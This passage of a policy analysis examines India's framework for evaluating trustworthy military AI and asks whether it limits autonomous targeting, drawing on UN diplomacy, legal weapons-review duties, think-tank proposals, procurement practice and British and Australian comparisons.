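Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine, while developing or acquiring a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. At the expert group's March 2026 session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited this as an existing legal obligation and argued that the group's draft should become binding too.

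India is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it as treaty law. It is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and customary law forbids it to use indiscriminate weapons. Some lawyers argue that a state cannot honour these duties without checking its weapons first, but this implied obligation is less certain than an explicit treaty rule. The 2019 guiding principles, which India supports, also call for such checks in accordance with each state's legal obligations.

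India does not appear to have published a procedure for legal reviews. Its 2025 working paper recommends testing, certification, automatic deactivation features and periodic technical reviews, all as voluntary measures, but it does not recommend legal reviews. A technical review could show that a munition hits the vehicles its developers intended, but not whether an army may lawfully use it in a town.

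### India at the UN in 2026

In June 2026, states met in Geneva for the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, which India co-sponsored. According to NDTV, India's representative said talks on autonomous weapons should reflect "operational realities" and respect national jurisdictions. India held a side event the same day to present its framework for trustworthy military AI. India's earlier *UNSG Submission*, a statement of its views to the Secretary-General, listed the five ETAI principles and offered them as a foundation for international discussions on regulation.

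On 21 October, member of parliament Kamaljeet Sehrawat told the First Committee that India had developed a domestic framework for evaluating trustworthiness, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). Indian delegates thus cite a framework meant for developers and evaluators as part of India's diplomatic case that it can govern its own military AI.

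The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The report includes a set of elements for a future agreement but leaves its legal form open. This weakens the claim that states do not yet share enough common ground to negotiate, though agreeing on elements is easier than agreeing on binding definitions.

The convention's members considered the report at their review conference in November. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed 98 states in favour of binding rules. On 21 November, the conference agreed to start developing rules, with 2028 as the target. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had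 weakened the text. The conference did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding.

It is unclear what India argued for at the conference. Since the convention works by consensus, India must have chosen not to block the decision. The outcome suits its stated preferences well, because the talks stay in its chosen forum and a voluntary declaration is still possible. News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026) reported that, within days, India told the Security Council that human oversight, international law and respect for national sovereignty must remain central to the use of AI in conflict. The reference to sovereignty fits India's 2025 working paper, which would leave each state to implement any new rules according to its own policies.

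## Whether the framework limits autonomous targeting

Everything public about the ETAI framework describes an evaluation standard, which specifies how well a system must perform, such as "The software must find 95% of tanks in rain." Autonomous targeting, in which a machine selects and attacks a target without a human decision on that target, is mainly a matter for rules on use. These specify what a system may do and who must approve it, such as "An officer must approve each target before the munition attacks."

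India has made a clear commitment that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stated this at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, according to the Government of India's *Statement by India* (2026). The commitment does not depend on how accurate machines become. Misri mentioned the ETAI framework separately.

### How a weapon could pass

An evaluator could pass a weapon on all five ETAI principles even if it attacks targets with no human decision on any of them. Consider a munition that circles over a road and attacks military vehicles. It finds them in dust and haze, and decoys rarely fool it. It shuts down on command, and hackers cannot take it over. Its developers have documented the training data, and it records every detection. It raises no more false alarms in farming districts than elsewhere, and nobody can extract the surveillance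 footage used to train it. Requiring an operator to approve each attack would not change the munition's detection scores, because they measure the software and not the orders under which soldiers use it.

The unpublished criteria could close this gap. Under safety, for instance, DRDO might have written that no weapon may fire until an operator confirms the target. Such a design requirement would also restrict how the weapon is used, but no public summary mentions one. This kind of condition would fit more obviously under NATO's principles for military AI, which Pradhan lists. They include lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, and governability, which covers people's ability to intervene in a system or switch it off. ETAI has no equivalent heading for any of these three.

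Calling a weapon "trustworthy" can hide the fact that trust also depends on where it is used. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, Tate argues that trust in AI is not a single thing and that designers cannot simply build it in. A commander might reasonably trust a munition over an empty desert but not trust the same munition, with the same test results, outside a market.

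### Whether strict tests could do the same job

A demanding test could still restrict autonomous targeting in practice. If two in three of the vehicles a classifier flags are civilian, no sensible evaluator would let it attack on its own, though it might help an analyst find vehicles. Evaluators who set higher pass marks for riskier uses could approve the software for advice and reject it for attack. The army would then have to keep a person in the loop because the software was not good enough to work without one.

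The Institute for Defense Analyses describes the purpose of testing in similar terms, in work publicised by the Naval Postgraduate School. The authorities who regulate a system need enough justified confidence in it before they permit its use. Where the evidence is too weak, the armed forces must either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or limit what they do. The institute also warns that people may be unable to interact in the necessary ways with a system that functions as intended, a problem that testing the software alone would miss.

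This reply depends on someone having the power to refuse a system, and no public document gives ETAI's evaluators that power. The restriction would also end once a munition's software met the pass mark, because the test would then give no further reason to keep a person involved.

In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, India supported the view that AI could improve compliance with humanitarian law. If a machine made fewer mistakes than tired soldiers, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths. But states that want to ban autonomous weapons also argue that these weapons reduce people to target objects, and a lower error rate does not address that objection. Laboratory tests cannot show in advance whether the civilian harm from an attack would be excessive, because that depends on who is nearby and what the attack would achieve that day.

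Human approval can also fail as a safeguard. *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS* (Madhavan, 2025) recounts reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system called Lavender had identified as a target in Gaza. A human still formally made the final decision. A rule requiring approval therefore needs to ensure that the person has enough time and information to refuse, and good evaluation helps by showing which outputs to doubt.

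### Claims that ETAI secures human control

Meghna Pradhan made the strongest claim for the framework in May 2025, writing for MP-IDSA that it institutionalises human-in-the-loop safeguards and compliance with humanitarian law throughout a military system's life. If so, ETAI would restrict autonomous targeting. However, Pradhan's only cited source for this is the defence ministry's launch statement, which mentions neither these safeguards nor compliance with humanitarian law. Pradhan may have known more than the citation shows, since DRDO had given a talk on ETAI at an MP-IDSA seminar four months earlier.

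Pradhan's recommendations fit poorly with the claim. Pradhan urges defence planners to build human-in-the-loop controls into any Indian prototypes of autonomous weapons, and calls for standards to test whether autonomous systems comply with humanitarian law. Both recommendations would be less pressing if ETAI already provided such controls and standards. Pradhan may have used "human in the loop" in the wide sense of people checking data and outputs during development. That would make the claim more plausible, but such checks would not stop the finished weapon from choosing its own targets.

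India's diplomats have not made the same claim. In the 2025 submission, India called human judgement and oversight essential in one paragraph and listed the ETAI principles in another, without linking them. Misri's speech did the same. They wanted to show that India uses military AI responsibly, so the diplomats had good reason to mention a human approval requirement if ETAI contained one. Their silence is some evidence against Pradhan's reading, though a short speech leaves out many things.

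In June 2026, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. This principle does not rule out autonomous targeting, because an army can hold a commander responsible for launching a munition that selects its own target.

In a second favourable account, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, former foreign ministry official Ballawar (2026) calls the framework an attempt to "operationalize the principle of human control". Ballawar cites Misri's speech and the principles of reliability, safety and transparency. Those principles could help a commander judge whether to believe a machine's warning of an incoming missile, so they support human control in a loose sense, but they do not reserve any decision for a human. Misri's separate commitment does that for nuclear weapons.

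Lawyers at JSA are more cautious. Pandit and Nahar credit the defence ministry with the ETAI framework, but list compliance with humanitarian law and transparency in AI decision-making among the challenges India still faces. Pandit and Kishore acknowledge that the framework's principles may appear abstract, and say their aim is to let soldiers, decision-makers and the public trust military technology. The public cannot read the criteria, and would have more reason to trust the technology if it could.

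### What a limit on use could look like

The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, has proposed the kind of rules that ETAI's public summaries lack. Its paper *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* does not mention ETAI. Madhavan, who also writes for Takshashila, lists ETAI once in a table of countries' policy documents but does not assess it.

The institution would restrict how long autonomous weapons operate and how large an area they cover. Weapons that can loiter for long periods could not attack targets autonomously. Those with little ability to loiter could navigate and identify targets themselves, but a designated operator would still control the final attack. On land, operators would have to confirm targets and check for surrender. Weapons with large explosive payloads would face tighter limits, and no autonomous weapon could be part of a nuclear force.

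Madhavan focuses on loitering because a weapon with more endurance and range meets more potential targets, and so has more chances to pick a wrong one. Suppose a munition mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones and attacks the first vehicle it takes for a target. One civilian vehicle passes each minute, and no military vehicles are on the road. If the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the false alarm rate (here 2%) and *n* is the number of vehicles that have passed.

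| Time over the road | Civilian vehicles seen | Chance of attacking one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 45% |
| 3 hours | 180 | 97% |

The software is identical in every row, and a test of its false alarm rate would give 2% each time. Limiting flights to five minutes instead of three hours would cut the risk by about nine-tenths without changing the software. Madhavan calls the risk directly proportional to a weapon's ability to loiter, which is roughly right here for short flights, before an error becomes almost certain. Evaluators could account for flight time when setting a pass mark, but their result would mean little unless someone also held commanders to the flight time the evaluators had assumed.

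Takshashila's proposal is stricter than India's official position, which does not count a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is in or on the loop. The proposal would count a weapon with autonomous functions as an autonomous weapon even when a person oversees it, and would make human oversight a condition of using it. It places fully autonomous lethal weapons in a class of "unacceptable risk" but proposes guidelines instead of a ban, because Takshashila thinks countries would not agree to a ban. It also sets no maximum flight time or area, so the armed forces would still have to set those limits.

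### Whether anyone has to use the framework

Gowri, writing in 2025 for the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, a defence think tank in Delhi, finds that Indian defence AI governance "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". Gowri counts ETAI among the foundations of that governance. Gowri criticises the lack of enforcement but wants the armed forces to move gradually to autonomy, with a human in the loop at first. Under that plan, a good ETAI result could be used to justify removing the human from the loop.

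Gowri also wants the military to keep assessing systems after deployment, and cites a proposal from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, to review them repeatedly and add situations missing from the original data. These reviews could catch a weapon whose performance had declined, but they would protect people only if they came with the authority to withdraw it.

An ETAI requirement could enter a weapons purchase at several stages. The service could include it in its written requirements, the ministry could ask for it in the request for proposals, or officials could accept the delivered system only if it passes an assessment. Contracts could also cite the ETAI criteria if the Directorate of Standardisation turned them into a defence standard. Gowri describes how the armed forces standardise their requirements through this directorate, which also adopts civilian Indian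 standards, but doesn't connect the process to ETAI.

It is unclear whether any procurement rule, contract or acceptance trial requires an ETAI assessment. The purchasing rules that Gowri cites date from April 2024, before ETAI's launch, but the ministry could have added a requirement since. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, devoted a report to the link between military procurement and responsible AI, so the idea of using purchases this way is not obscure. The defence minister could answer the question in Parliament without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

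In its 2025 submission and in Misri's speech, India also did not name any system that had passed or failed. Press accounts of its later UN statements, including the one IANS reported in October 2026, don't mention any either. India may be keeping results secret because publishing them could reveal a system's weaknesses to an enemy. But the ministry could, with little risk, publish how many systems were assessed and how many failed.

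Official wording leaves some doubt about when the framework was ready. General Chauhan launched it in October 2024, but in the 2025 submission India said it "is developing" the framework. By February 2026, Misri said India "has developed" it. The earlier phrase may be careless drafting, or DRDO may have kept working on the text after the launch.

The armed forces have been buying systems that would be good candidates for assessment under ETAI. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi, 2026), published by the Observer Research Foundation, describes ETAI's launch in one paragraph without evaluating it, but says more about the weapons. In February 2023, 20 months before the launch, the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, which can reportedly hit targets 50 km or more beyond the front. Its armed drones can home in on bunkers, artillery and moving columns of armoured vehicles. The air force has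 ordered 200 AI-powered drones for swarm attacks from the Delhi-based company Veda Aeronautics.

Joshi does not say whether a person approves each of the swarm's targets, or mention an ETAI assessment of either system. Homing in on a moving column could mean following a target that an operator has already chosen, which takes much less autonomy than choosing one. If the framework applies only to new projects, the army's swarm could stay in service without an assessment. A software update would be a natural time to require one, especially if it gave the drones more freedom to select targets.

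In October 2026, the Indian AI company Sarvam signed a five-year agreement with the defence ministry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Sarvam will build and deploy applications for operations, training and decision support across the armed forces. Decision-support software that ranks possible targets can heavily influence an attack when the person approving it is in a hurry, even though this is not autonomous targeting. It is unclear whether the agreement requires ETAI assessments.

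Zain Pandit of JSA reports that experts want stronger enforcement, including a Defence AI Regulatory Authority, mandatory ethical assessments, and more computing infrastructure for secure military testing. Mandatory assessments would prevent developers from ignoring the criteria, but they would restrict autonomous targeting only if assessors also had to examine what the weapon is allowed to do. Requiring assessors to apply ETAI's five published principles would not guarantee this.

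A regulator could make assessments more independent of DRDO. Placing it outside the defence ministry would give it more freedom to reject a weapon, but its staff would need access to secret designs and test results. India already requires certification for military aircraft, which is done by the Centre for Military Airworthiness and Certification, a part of DRDO. A similar arrangement for AI would probably be easier to set up than a new authority, though it would leave one part of DRDO judging the work of other parts.

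At a discussion The Week covered in April 2025, Air Marshal Rajeev Sachdeva called India's Information Technology Act "completely inadequate" for defence AI and asked for distinct legal frameworks, but he also warned lawmakers against binding the military. A law could address much of his concern by leaving tactics to commanders while still specifying which attacks a person must approve.

### Britain and Australia

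Britain also began with principles. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI, along with defined roles and responsibilities, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). In 2024 it added JSP 936, a policy that gives more detailed directions for all of British defence. India's unpublished 2026 military AI policy may similarly add detail to ETAI.

The British report comes from the ministry's responsible AI senior officers, so outsiders at least know which post to ask about the policy. Australia seeks to preserve "individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes", according to its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026). The published ETAI material neither creates a responsible post nor assigns accountability to individuals.

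Both countries also have a firmer duty than India to review the legality of new weapons, because they are parties to Additional Protocol I. Britain published an account of its review procedure in 2016, but India does not appear to have published one.

The contrast with India is weaker when it comes to approving a particular attack. Madhavan notes that Britain opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording is about as flexible as the language India has accepted at the UN. According to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published Australian doctrine has yet to set the standard for judging the decision of a commander who has less than 90 seconds to authorise a strike that AI has recommended.
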